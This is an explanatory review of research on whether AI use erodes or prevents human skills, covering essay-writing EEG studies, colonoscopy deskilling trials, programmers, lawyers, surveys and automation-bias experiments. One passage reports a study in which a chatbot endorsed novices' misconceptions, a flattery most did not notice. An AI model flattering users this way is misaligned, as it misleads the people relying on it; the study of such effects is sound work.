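The best-known study of AI and thinking is *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), by Kosmyna and colleagues, in which 54 adults wrote short essays. It supports much weaker conclusions than the larger trials do.

*A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues, 2026) summarises the results of an experiment in which people wrote essays in three 20-minute sessions over four months. One group could use only ChatGPT, one could search the web without AI, and one had no outside help. Everyone wore a headset with 32 electrodes that recorded the brain's electrical activity (electroencephalography, or EEG). People in the ChatGPT group were worse at quoting from the essays they had just written. Their EEG recordings also had lower connectivity, which means that signals from different parts of the brain were less closely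 related.

Both results come from sessions in which the ChatGPT group still had ChatGPT. They show that people were less involved in writing the essay, as expected if AI wrote much of it, but they do not show that people became worse at writing. Forgetting a sentence that AI wrote is weak evidence about the ability to write one.

Only a fourth session resembled the experiments described above. Participants swapped conditions, so some who had been using ChatGPT had to write without it. Just 18 of the 54 took part, counting both directions of the swap. They volunteered for the session and may differ from those who didn't return.

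Critics have focused on the study's small sample and on what people claim the study shows. In an investment newsletter piece also titled *Your brain on ChatGPT*, Klement calls the small number of participants, 18 in each of three groups, the study's main weakness. Liu and colleagues list the study among those with small samples. The news article *Your brain and ChatGPT* says that AI can deplete essential mental processes and build up what Kosmyna and colleagues call cognitive debt. Jolakoski and colleagues reply to such claims that the findings concern behaviour and brain activity during a task and do not establish permanent brain damage. They regard irreversible decline from AI as a hypothesis not yet confirmed.

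The study does offer some evidence on writing, which the larger trials leave out. People who can't remember what their own essay says will struggle to defend it in a meeting or an oral exam, even if their writing ability is unchanged.

### From half an hour to years of use

The larger experiments tend to find smaller effects. The two with by far the most participants, the plain chatbot in Turkey and the second fractions experiment, both found a gap of about 0.2 standard deviations. The reading experiment found 0.42 with 168 people, and the Trio trial found 0.74 with 52. The true effects may differ because the tasks do, and AI could well harm learning a new tool more than revising fractions. But small studies are also more likely to attract attention when they happen to find a large effect, so 0.2 is a safer guess than 0.7 for the effect of a single session.

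Such a gap would usually be easy to close. Someone who let AI do 35 minutes of Trio programming has missed at most 35 minutes of practice, and could presumably catch up in about that time. The loss becomes serious only if this happens every day and the person never makes up the practice.

People who use AI every day might keep learning less. In Turkey, most students with the plain chatbot kept asking it for answers in all four sessions, even though they sat an exam without it each time. They had little reason to change, because they didn't realise they were learning less. Other people might change their habits once they noticed. After the Trio quiz, some programmers in the AI group wrote that they had been lazy or wished they had paid more attention. None of these trials followed people long enough to see whether they changed their habits.

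Adding up the small losses would not reliably estimate the long-run effect either. If each of 100 lessons set a student back 0.2 standard deviations and the losses accumulated, the student would end up 20 standard deviations behind, which is absurd. Later lessons go over earlier material, teachers notice who is struggling, and students revise before important exams. How much of the loss remains after that is unknown, and only a trial lasting a school year or longer could measure it.

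Nearly all of these results are about never-skilling. The Turkish students were learning mathematics, the programmers were learning Trio, and Barcaui's undergraduates were learning about AI. In each case the people with AI probably learned less than they could have, but there is no sign that they lost any ability. The adults who did fractions and reading already had those skills, but fifteen minutes with a chatbot can't have erased them. Part of the change seems to have been in their willingness to try.

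An experiment on deskilling would need people who are already skilled, such as accountants or translators. Researchers would give half of them AI for a year, keep it from the rest, and test everyone without it before and after. Few employers would agree to withhold a useful tool from half their staff for that long, so most of the evidence about experienced workers comes from observing workplaces that adopt AI.

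## Field studies and surveys of people who use AI at work

Colonoscopy studies provide the best evidence so far on whether experienced workers lose skills after they get AI. During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the patient's bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, while the AI analyzes the same video and marks anything suspicious. Many hospitals already track each doctor's adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, because higher rates go with fewer cancers later. Researchers can therefore check whether doctors' detection rates without AI have fallen since they started using it. A team in Poland found that they had, while teams in Japan and Norway found no decline.

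### The drop in Poland

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres. Each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and their experience averaged nearly 28 years. The centres introduced AI in late 2021 as part of a trial that used it on some days and not on others. The main analysis compares colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without AI in the three months after.

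In examinations done without AI, the doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before AI was introduced and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) afterwards. At the earlier rate, they would have found adenomas in about 184 of the later patients, 39 more than they did.

The difference is about 6 percentage points. Its standard error, which measures how much the difference would vary by chance from one sample of patients to another, is:

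√(0.284 × 0.716 ÷ 795 + 0.224 × 0.776 ÷ 648) ≈ 0.023

The 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors, or 4.5 points, on either side of the difference, from roughly 1.6 to 10.5 points. Chance alone is therefore an unlikely explanation.

### What else changed

The confidence interval does not account for confounders, which are other things that changed at the same time and could have caused the drop. The most important is that Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022. This gave the centres room for more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations in the study rose from 795 before AI was introduced to 1,382 afterwards, counting those done with AI. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas.

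The later patients were slightly younger, which should lower the detection rate, and more of them were men, which should raise it. Adjusting for age and sex barely changed the result. But the adjustment used only two age groups, under 60 and over, and the researchers did not know why more than a third of the patients had come for a colonoscopy. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, thinks the adjustment probably missed some differences between the earlier and later patients. Zhou also notes that the study did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, so nobody can tell whether they had begun to hurry.

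The drop also varied a lot between centres:

| Centre | Before AI | After AI, unaided | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58 of 197 (29.4%) | 33 of 157 (21.0%) | −8.4 |
| 2 | 43 of 198 (21.7%) | 23 of 110 (20.9%) | −0.8 |
| 3 | 79 of 199 (39.7%) | 53 of 192 (27.6%) | −12.1 |
| 4 | 46 of 201 (22.9%) | 36 of 189 (19.0%) | −3.8 |

Adenoma detection rates fell most at the two centres where they had been highest. Perhaps the doctors there had more skill to lose. Some of the drop could also be regression to the mean, as Budzyń and colleagues mention. If a centre happened to see many patients with adenomas in autumn 2021, its rate would probably have fallen in 2022 even if its doctors were as good as ever.

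In the months after AI was introduced, doctors using it found adenomas in 186 of 734 examinations, or 25.3%. That was about 3 points higher than their rate without AI in the same months but, surprisingly, 3 points lower than their rate before they had AI. The second difference could be due to chance, but if it is real, these centres found adenomas less often after adopting AI, even in examinations that used it.

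Budzyń and colleagues treat this as a warning about earlier trials. In pooled trials, the benefit of AI was about 8 points, but if having AI made doctors worse on the days without it, some of that benefit came from a weaker comparison group. A change in the patients would explain the 6-point drop in detection equally well. If doctors working exactly as before would have found adenomas in only 25.4% of the 2022 patients, half of the drop would be due to the patients and half to the doctors. The study had no comparison group of similar centres that never got AI, which would have shown how much detection fell anyway.

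### Lost skill or less attention

Even if AI caused the whole drop, the doctors may not have lost any skill. They still did nearly half of their examinations without AI, so they were hardly out of practice, and three months is a short time to lose an ability built over decades. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated and less focused without it. They cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less during a colonoscopy when AI was on, and another in which doctors reading mammograms detected less when they expected AI support.

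van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter that shares the study's title, offer a kinder interpretation. When a tool reliably does part of a job, people may practise that part less and spend their attention on something else, such as making sure the camera sees the whole lining of the bowel. They think this becomes unsafe only if hospitals let doctors lose the ability to manage when the AI is off or wrong, and they recommend regular practice without it. This is plausible, but the Polish study did not show doctors getting better at anything else.

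The study also did not show that patients came to harm. Doctors found about as many advanced adenomas per examination after AI was introduced as before, and they found cancer in eight patients after, compared with six before. In their reply to the letters, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori said the study generated a hypothesis for proper trials to test.

### Three years in Japan

*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed doctors at one Japanese centre from January 2021 to December 2023. The centre put AI in half of its examination rooms, so the same doctors regularly worked both with and without it. The analysis covered 4,712 patients, split equally between the two kinds of room and matched for characteristics that might affect the result.

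Doctors whose adenoma detection rate was at least 25% before AI was introduced got better at finding adenomas without AI, while those who started below 25% showed no significant change. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, called the study a reassuring signal.

The study found no decline, but AI could still have held back the doctors' skills, because doctors often improve over three years whether or not they have AI. If a doctor would have improved by 5 points without AI but improved by only 2 with it, the study would show no decline, even though AI had reduced the improvement by 3 points. Like the Polish study, this one did not compare its doctors with doctors who never had AI.

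In February 2026 the journal Endoscopy published an exchange of letters about a different problem. Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, noticed that the Japanese doctors found more large adenomas and more cancers in the rooms without AI. They suggest that AI may distract doctors with tiny growths that rarely matter. If so, a doctor's adenoma detection rate could rise while the examination became less useful to the patient.

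The Japanese team's *Reply to Henry and East* confirms that the group without AI had more high-grade adenomas (4.6% against 3.0%), which are closer to becoming cancer, and more invasive cancers (1.8% against 0.7%). But the cancers averaged 20.6 millimetres across, and a doctor is unlikely to overlook something that big because of a box on the screen. The team thinks the two groups of patients probably differed in some way that the matching didn't account for.

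The reply's percentages also do not match its counts. It reports 79 high-grade adenomas without AI and 72 with it. The study's abstract lists 2,356 patients in each group, so the rates would be 3.4% and 3.1%, which are nearly the same. The 31 and 16 cancers would be 1.3% and 0.7%. The case for distraction therefore rests mainly on 15 extra cancers, and patients were not randomly assigned to rooms.

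### Taking AI away in Norway

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing for a lasting loss of skill. Mori also worked on the Polish study. Thirteen Norwegian doctors worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp (any growth on the bowel lining) of at least 5 millimetres, because Norway's national register already records this.

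| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After losing AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced | 216 of 678 (31.9%) | 257 of 651 (39.5%) | 173 of 476 (36.3%) |
| 6 experienced | 304 of 1,075 (28.3%) | 291 of 1,088 (26.7%) | 284 of 1,045 (27.2%) |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. In the table, they seem to have kept some of the benefit afterward, but this gain almost disappears when the analysis accounts for who did the examinations. Three of the seven doctors did fewer than 30 examinations each in the last phase, and doctors with relatively high rates did most of the other examinations.

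The experienced doctors are the relevant comparison with those in Poland. Their rate fell by about 1 point, with a simple margin of error from a fall of about 5 points to a rise of about 3. This is evidence against a lasting loss as large as 6 points, but not against a smaller one.

However, AI made no clear difference to the experienced doctors even while they were using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that some may have been unenthusiastic about the software. Doctors who largely ignored it would not have come to rely on it, so their results are weak evidence about doctors who do.

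Pedersen and colleagues think both results could be right because the studies tested doctors at different times. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped using it. If doctors relax when they are used to having help, they might recover once they know it is gone. The loss would then matter mainly on days when the software fails.

The results from Japan count against this explanation, because doctors there also alternated between working with and without AI, and no decline appeared. Either the effect depends on the place and the people, or the Japanese doctors' growing experience hid it, or much of the Polish drop came from a change in patients. The last seems quite likely, given the 25.3% rate with AI. The three studies give little support to the idea that AI permanently damages this skill, though none followed doctors who had relied on AI for everything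 for years.

Press coverage has been gloomier. In *Is AI ruining our skills?*, Lenharo (2026) presented the Polish result as showing how quickly AI can erode abilities, and did not mention Japan or Norway. Sánchez (2026) is more careful in the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, and describes the evidence of harm as coming from single or limited studies that do not establish how large the effects are or how long they last.

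Limited evidence suggests that AI could even help beginners learn. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) concluded in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that training with AI improved doctors' later colonoscopies. But they compared only six doctors, too few to separate the effect of the training from differences in talent.

### Accountants who lost their software

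Using AI on some days for three months is a mild test of whether people lose skills. Accountants in a 2018 study by Tapani Rinta-Kahila and colleagues had used an automated system continuously for more than a decade. The system did routine parts of their work, though it was not AI. Lenharo reports that when the accountants lost the system, they had forgotten how to do several of those tasks.

The accountants' case is closer to what people fear about AI than anything in the colonoscopy studies. The accountants had no reason to practise, and nothing went wrong until they no longer had the software. They also forgot mental procedures, the kind of skill that pilots lose most easily.

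The result does not show how much expertise the workers lost, because forgetting the steps of a routine task is different from forgetting how accounting works. After ten years, an office will also have hired people who never did the work by hand. Their lack of skill would look the same to an employer, but it would be never-skilling rather than deskilling.

### Workers who learned from AI

A study of customer support found the opposite. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied agents who answered customers in text chats while AI suggested replies. With the AI, agents resolved about 15% more problems an hour on average, and newer and less skilled agents gained the most. Yao (2026) notes in *When the Scaffold Stays On* that when software outages stopped the suggestions, agents who had used the AI still handled chats faster than they had before they got it.

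Outages make a good natural test because agents do not choose when they happen. The result covers only speed, and agents also get faster with experience, so it cannot show exactly how much they learned from the AI. But it is hard to reconcile with a large loss of skill.

The results probably differ from Poland's because of what the AI showed people. The support AI had learned partly from the company's best agents, so each suggestion was an example of how a good agent would answer. Someone who reads hundreds of these will start to remember the useful ones. A box around a polyp shows a doctor where to look in this patient but is much less help in learning how to search the next one. The newer agents also had more left to learn than the Polish doctors, who had been doing colonoscopies for decades.

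Yao also describes an experiment by Autor and colleagues on practising patent lawyers, which is particularly relevant to writing because patents require precise prose. Over three months, AI improved the drafts that lawyers wrote with it. On a later task without AI, senior lawyers who had used it did better than those who had not. Junior lawyers who had used it did no better or worse on average than those who had not, but more of them got good scores and more got poor ones.

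Autor and colleagues think AI sped up learning for some of the juniors and replaced it for others. An average effect of zero could therefore hide a serious problem. If half of a firm's juniors learn twice as much as normal and the other half learn nothing, the average is the same as if they all learned at the normal rate.

Experience does not always protect people, though. Yao cites a 2022 study by Dell'Acqua in which recruiters with a very good AI tool stopped paying attention, deferred to it and stopped improving. A tool can also prevent learning without doing people's thinking for them. Surgical robots let the senior surgeon control much more of the operation from a console, with less help from trainees. In a 2019 study, Beane found that the usual ways of learning surgery stopped working when hospitals brought in these robots, although some trainees found other ways to learn.

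### Elite programmers

Yao's own study covers 10,419 people who used Codeforces, a website where programmers practise and compete, between 2018 and 2025. Nobody on Codeforces enforces a ban on AI. Some users also enter the International Olympiad in Informatics, for school pupils, or the International Collegiate Programming Contest, for university teams. Both are major contests that forbid AI and supervise contestants in person, so Yao can relate how people practise to how they perform without AI.

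Yao could not see who used AI. The study instead looks for traces that AI might leave in someone's practice record:

- They solve more problems on the first attempt.
- They make fewer attempts at each problem they solve.
- They make fewer quick corrections after an error.

Among people never listed as contestants at the supervised events, those with a stronger AI-like pattern improved less after ChatGPT came out. Each additional standard deviation in the pattern was associated with a rating gain about 18 points smaller, a difference of roughly 6% of the average gain. Among those who were listed, the association was weaker and could have been due to chance.

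In the university contest, by contrast, a bigger shift towards the AI-like pattern among competitors who started in the AI era was associated with higher team scores, though the result fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.055). Yao's explanation is that some people let AI do the practice for them, while others still do the work and use AI to explain or check it. Qualifying rounds without AI keep out most of the first group, so most AI users who reach the final are in the second.

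This explanation is reasonable, but the study does not prove it. Good programmers also solve problems on the first attempt, so the pattern may partly reflect ability. The shift towards first-attempt solutions did not closely match the release of either ChatGPT or GitHub Copilot, an earlier AI coding tool. The finalists are also an unusual group, so their success with AI is weak evidence of how AI affects an ordinary student with a deadline.

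The 6% difference might understate the harm. Codeforces ratings measure skill relative to other users, so if AI made everyone on the site learn less, the average rating need not fall. People can also use AI in the site's contests, which would raise their ratings without making them better programmers. However, the difference might also reflect which people choose to use AI.

### What usage records leave out

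Yao had to guess at AI use from practice records. AI companies can see the AI use but not the skill, a problem that Fan calls the stock–formation gap. The stock is the skill people already have, and formation is the building of new skill. Usage records mostly show people using skills they already have, and give very little evidence of whether anyone is gaining more.

An engineer and a student might ask AI to write the same piece of code and accept its answer. The engineer has written similar code a hundred times and wants to save ten minutes, while the student was supposed to learn how to write it. The records of the two conversations could be identical, although only the student has missed a chance to learn.

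Companies sort conversations by how people work with the AI. In one large set of Anthropic's records, about 57% of conversations were collaborative, and in the other 43% people mostly handed over the task. These figures don't show how many people were learning. Fan points out that a person can follow hints without thinking, or ask for a complete answer and then check every line. Nearly half of students' conversations with Claude were direct requests with little back-and-forth, but Anthropic acknowledges that these labels do not establish what anyone learned.

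Websites that also test their users provide better evidence. Fan cites a study of 3.2 million interactions on a learning platform. After ChatGPT's release, students spent less time on problems that AI could easily solve. Their scores rose on unsupervised work but fell on supervised tests of what they remembered.

Fan proposes asking AI users for permission to link their records to tests they take without AI, and randomly varying whether the AI gives them answers, hints or feedback. This would measure learning among ordinary users, though people who agree to take tests may be more interested in learning than those who refuse.

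### Surveys of workers

Surveys reach more kinds of workers than any of these studies, but most ask people about their abilities instead of testing them. In a 2025 survey, Lee and colleagues collected 936 examples of how 319 people had used generative AI at work. People generally said thinking took less effort with AI. Those who trusted the AI more reported less critical thinking, and those with more confidence in their own abilities reported more.

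People who make less effort when they use AI may still be able to do the same work without it. To find out, a researcher would have to test them without the AI. The survey by Lee and colleagues is useful for showing where people might be missing practice, but it cannot show whether they have lost any ability.

Gerlich's 2025 study of 666 people in Britain reported a very strong negative correlation (−0.68) between using AI tools and critical thinking. It is often cited as stronger evidence for this reason, but the correlation does not show that AI weakened anyone's thinking. People who dislike thinking hard may use AI more, and younger people may use it more and score lower for other reasons.

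The strength of the correlation is a reason for caution, because few habits are so strongly related to an ability and Gerlich's study relied heavily on self-reports. People who like to think of themselves as independent-minded may say both that they question what they read and that they rarely rely on AI. Those answers would be correlated even if neither was accurate. Retesting the same people over several years, as the GPS researchers did, would be more convincing.

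People are also poor judges of their own skills, as the pilots and the Turkish students were, so surveys that ask them whether they have lost skills are not reliable evidence either way.

News reports often misdescribe what surveys asked. Lenharo wrote that 77% of US physicians were worried about losing their skills through over-reliance on AI. The figure comes from Wolters Kluwer's *2026 Future Ready Healthcare Survey Report* (2026), for which the company asked, "How concerned are you about deskilling?" It also asked patients, and 68% were concerned. The patients cannot have been worried about losing their own medical skills, so the 77% probably includes many doctors who were thinking about the profession in general.

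The sample was also fairly small, at 355 clinicians, doctors and nurses combined, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Wolters Kluwer Health survey examines AI use and concerns among clinicians, patients*. Wolters Kluwer sells medical information and software to hospitals, and its report argues that AI tools should be purpose-built and reliable. The company benefits when people worry about careless use of general chatbots. Firms that sell training or consulting have a similar interest in publishing surveys about declining skills, since they sell the remedy. Their figures may be accurate, but they deserve little weight unless the firm publishes its questions and has tested people's skills as well as asking about them.

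The American Medical Association (AMA) asked more precise questions in its 2026 survey. The AMA's *More than 80% of physicians use AI professionally* reports that 88% of doctors had at least some concern about AI and skill loss, and 70% were very or somewhat concerned about the medical students and junior doctors now in training. But only 28% were concerned about losing their own skills, according to Fierce Healthcare's *AMA: Physicians' use of AI doubled from 2023 to 2026*. Among early-career doctors, the figure was 35%.

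The gap between 70% and 28% could mean that doctors see never-skilling as the bigger danger, which would fit most of the experiments. It could also mean that they overrate themselves, as the pilots did.

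## Whether people need a skill to think well or to check AI's work

Losing a skill, or never acquiring it, matters only if people still need it. One common reply to the obsolescence argument is that people need to write to think. Another is that nobody can supervise a machine's work without the skill to do that work. Both replies could be true even if AI produces the better document or diagnosis.

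### Graham's argument

A well-known version of the first reply comes from the programmer and investor Paul Graham (2024), in *Writes and Write-Nots*. He predicts that in a couple of decades few people will be able to write, and reasons as follows:

1. Writing well is hard because it requires clear thinking, which is hard.
2. Many jobs require writing, so nearly everyone in them had to learn. The only ways out were to pay someone or to plagiarise.
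3. AI removes that pressure, both at school and at work.
4. The people who write passably will disappear, leaving good writers and people who can't write at all.
5. Some thinking can only be done by writing, so people who can't write will be unable to do it.

Graham accepts that skills often vanish without much harm, as blacksmithing did. Step 5 is his reason for treating writing differently, but it does not follow from step 1. Good writing may require clear thinking even if many clear thinkers never write, just as running a marathon requires strong legs even though many people with strong legs never run one. His main support for step 5 is a remark by the computer scientist Leslie Lamport: "If you're thinking without writing, you only think you're thinking." Socrates, who as far as anyone knows wrote no philosophy, is an apparent counterexample.

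Graham also says that a surprising number of people have always had trouble writing. If they could not think either, the world he fears existed long before ChatGPT. He could answer that bad writers still had to try and that trying did them good, which is a weaker claim but one that researchers can test.

### What the writing experiments found

*The Effects of Writing on Learning in Science, Social Studies, and Mathematics* (Graham, Kiuhara and MacKay, 2020) pooled 56 experiments in which schoolchildren wrote about what they were studying. It found that writing improved learning by 0.30 standard deviations, enough to move an average pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 62nd.

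The effect hardly varied by subject or age, as the breakdown in Clearing House Unterricht's *Learning through Writing* (2023) shows:

| Group | Studies | Effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 26 | 0.31 | 0.16 to 0.48 |
| Social studies | 8 | 0.31 | 0.10 to 0.52 |
| Mathematics | 21 | 0.32 | 0.16 to 0.48 |
| Elementary school | 19 | 0.29 | 0.18 to 0.40 |
| Middle school | 18 | 0.30 | 0.07 to 0.53 |
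| High school | 18 | 0.30 | 0.06 to 0.54 |
| Writing to inform | 18 | 0.34 | 0.09 to 0.60 |
| Writing to argue | 7 | 0.42 | 0.17 to 0.67 |

The mathematics result is the most interesting, because pupils can do mathematics without writing prose. Writing to argue has the largest effect in the table, but that estimate comes from seven studies, and effects did not differ reliably between types of writing.

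The Hechinger Report calls writing's 0.3 effect on learning a medium boost, while the education writer Natalie Wexler, in *The Writing Effect*, calls the effect generally small and warns that the evidence is mixed.

The experiments support the claim that the effort of writing helps people think about a subject, but not that it is necessary, since pupils who didn't write still learned most of what the others did. They also tested what children knew about a school subject after writing was added to their lessons, which is very different from a manager giving up drafting memos after twenty years.

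### Talking it through, or editing a draft

Whether something else could replace writing depends on why writing helps. If it helps because pupils have to recall and organise what they know, then explaining the idea aloud to a sceptical colleague should have much of the same benefit. The colleague can also say when they don't follow. But it is easier to be vague in conversation, and writers can reread an argument and notice where it contradicts itself. The meta-analysis doesn't show whether talking works as well, because it compared writing only with not writing.

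Talking to a chatbot might also help people think well, if the chatbot objects when it should. In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo and Kazemitabaar (2025) had novices work on complex problems with two chatbots, one that endorsed their misconceptions and one that corrected them. Of these novices, 71% did not notice the flattery, and they rated the two chatbots equally helpful.

Editing AI drafts is roughly what Villasenor wants schools to teach. It takes some of the same thought as writing, since an editor has to ask whether one paragraph follows from another. But the AI has already chosen the main point and structure, which is often the hard part. Tsipursky suggests that what people do with AI's advice determines whether they learn from it. The customer support agents could revise a suggestion and see how the customer reacted, while a student who copies a solution skips the practice. By that reasoning,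 someone who has to defend the edited report in a meeting will learn more than someone who only corrects the punctuation. As Tsipursky says, this is only a hypothesis, because the studies did not vary how people used the advice.

Editors may also fail to notice that AI has changed what they think. A columnist in The Transmitter grants that an expert can probably spot a plainly wrong suggestion, but admits to judging AI's influence on their own writing by whether they feel influenced. The people who felt that AI's opinion paragraphs expressed their views better than their own paragraphs did may have been right, or reading AI's version may have shifted their views slightly, and asking them cannot show which happened.

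### Bainbridge's ironies

The argument that people need skills to supervise machines is much older than chatbots. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, wrote mainly about the operators of industrial plants. Her argument has several parts:

1. Designers see operators as unreliable, so they automate whatever they can. The operator is left with whatever the designers could not work out how to automate.
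2. The operator now watches the machine and takes over if it fails. But skills fade without use, so a formerly experienced operator may have become an inexperienced one.
3. When the operator has to take over, something is probably wrong with the plant. The job then calls for more skill than usual.
4. The operator also lacks a feel for what the plant is doing. People who ran plants by hand would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get it.
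5. People are bad at watching. Even a highly motivated person cannot attend to a display on which little happens for more than about half an hour. An alarm can do the watching, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm breaks. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without taking them in.
6. The company installed the machine because it does the job better than the operator. If human judgment was not good enough to make the decisions, it is hard to see how the operator can tell which of the machine's decisions to accept. Bainbridge calls this "an impossible task".
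7. The first operators get by on what they learned running the plant by hand. Later ones will never have learned it.

She concludes that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may need the most spending on training.

Air France flight 447 is a common example. In 2009, its automatic systems handed control to the crew after faulty airspeed readings, and the aircraft stalled and crashed into the Atlantic. Veitch, Dybvik and colleagues (2022), in *Collaborative Work with Highly Automated Marine Navigation Systems*, cite it as a case of skill degradation. But the line they quote from the accident report attributes the problem to the absence of any training in flying by hand at high altitude, which is closer to never-skilling (never learning the skill). In simulators, too, pilots who noticed a fault often failed to identify it.

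Veitch and colleagues also interviewed five navigators on two Norwegian ferries that can cross at the press of a few buttons. The navigators saw themselves as backup. Designers of automated ships described navigators as part of the control loop but mostly discounted the skills needed to take over.

Some of these points matter less in an office, where a person checking a report can spend an afternoon on it, while a reactor operator may have to act before the reactor overheats. The seventh point probably applies more strongly, since programmers who learned a new tool with AI did worst on debugging, the skill they would need to check its code. The sixth point is a problem for people who quote Bainbridge in defence of learning skills, because if AI is better than the expert, being an expert may not be enough to check it.

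### Whether expertise protects people from bad advice

For *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023), Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues gave 758 Boston Consulting Group consultants realistic tasks to do with or without GPT-4. On 18 tasks that the AI could handle, consultants who had it completed more work, finished faster and gave better answers. On one business problem that the researchers had picked because it was beyond the AI, consultants who had it were 19 percentage points less likely than those without it to find the correct solution.

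This doesn't prove that workers need skills to supervise AI, because these consultants had the skills. Their colleagues without AI solved the problem more often. Some of the consultants with AI did not use what they knew. The model is also more than three years old, and the researchers chose a problem it would fail, so the 19 points don't show how often this happens now.

An experiment on mammograms is better suited to testing whether more expertise helps. RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023) describes how Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to place 50 mammograms on a standard scale that guides what the doctor does next. For each one, the radiologists saw a category that they believed an AI had suggested. No AI was involved, because the researchers had written the suggestions themselves. The first 10 were all correct, to build trust, and 12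 of the other 40 were wrong. Sánchez gives the results:

| Radiologists | Number | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the AI's suggestion was right, the three groups were almost equally accurate, so a hospital could go a long time without noticing any difference between its novices and its veterans. When the suggestion was wrong, the veterans were accurate 45.5% of the time, more than twice as often as the novices. That figure is rough because there were only five veterans.

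Newer medical studies mostly agree that experience helps. *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support* reports a similar experiment on ear infections. It scored how far the supposed AI misled people, with scores above 1 meaning that it pulled them towards the wrong diagnosis. Medical students scored 1.4, and the score fell steadily with experience, to 0.9 among doctors with at least 11 years of it. In *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026) reviewed 45 studies. Two reported that experts were less likely than others to follow incorrect advice. Only two of the 45 took place in real clinics, and 12 used simulated AI.

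Experts may resist bad advice partly because they resist all advice. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) summarizes research in which experts tend to discount even recommendations that are better than their own judgment, while novices tend to follow poor ones. In the trial reported in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), 50 doctors worked through written cases with or without GPT-4. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* gives the median scores as 76% with it and 74% without, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. In the ear-infection study, however, the experienced doctors were also the least likely to stick with a wrong diagnosis when the advice was right.

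Knowing about AI does not seem to be enough to check its work. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial from summer 2025 with 44 doctors in Pakistan, who had all taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI's output critically. The doctors could consult diagnoses from ChatGPT-4o, and for half of them the researchers had planted errors in the diagnoses for three of the six cases. That half scored 14 points lower than the other half after adjustment. Since everyone had taken the course, the trial cannot show how much it helped.

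One experiment seems to suggest the opposite. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, showed teachers a piece of student work with a wrong grade attributed to either a colleague or an AI. More than 1,300 Greek teachers took part, according to Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*. They were less likely to correct a grade that was too harsh if they thought it came from AI, and those with postgraduate degrees were among the most deferential. But a postgraduate degree is not the same as years of marking. Younger teachers also deferred more, which fits the medical evidence that experience protects people from AI's errors.

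### Judging what one cannot do

In the Brookings essay, Villasenor uses a comparison with piano playing to argue that poor writers can still judge writing. The comparison holds when the task is to tell a concert pianist from a beginner. But AI rarely writes like a beginner, and checking its work is more like listening for one wrong note in a polished performance of an unfamiliar piece.

Villasenor is partly right, because people checking AI's work often need to know the subject more than they need to write well. A listener who knows a piece of music well will hear a wrong note even if they have never touched a piano. Similarly, a nurse who writes badly can spot a wrong dose in a leaflet that AI drafted, while a novelist might miss it. This supports the case for no longer teaching prose style, but it doesn't justify learning less about medicine.

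People who don't know a subject are bad at checking an AI's answers about it. For *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), Jones, Wong and colleagues wrote 30 two-choice questions about subjects such as physics and probability, hard enough that students in a preliminary test got only 47% right. Other participants then discussed five of the questions with an AI that nearly always argued for the right answer with some people and for the wrong answer with others. When people learned after each conversation whether their answer was correct, they came to follow the helpful AI 67% of the time and the unhelpful one 21%. Without that feedback, the unhelpful AI persuaded them 48% of the time and the helpful one 38%.

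Feedback can partly replace expertise. Someone who knows no meteorology can still check a forecast by waiting to see if it rains. But a business plan may take years to fail, and the writer of a mediocre essay may never get honest feedback on it.

Giving non-experts a method for checking AI's work has not worked well so far. *Confirmation bias* (2025) gave people AI-generated research questions to help them evaluate an AI's answers on specialist topics. The questions did not help overall, and in the first round people who had them did worse. Experts thought only half of the questions marked as high priority were likely to be useful, so better questions might help.

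AI seems to discourage people without expertise from admitting that they don't know. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* describes a 2026 study in which AI advice, much of it wrong, cut the share of people saying "I don't know" from 44% to 3%. Participants' accuracy fell from 27% to 9%, while their confidence rose from 30% to 76%.

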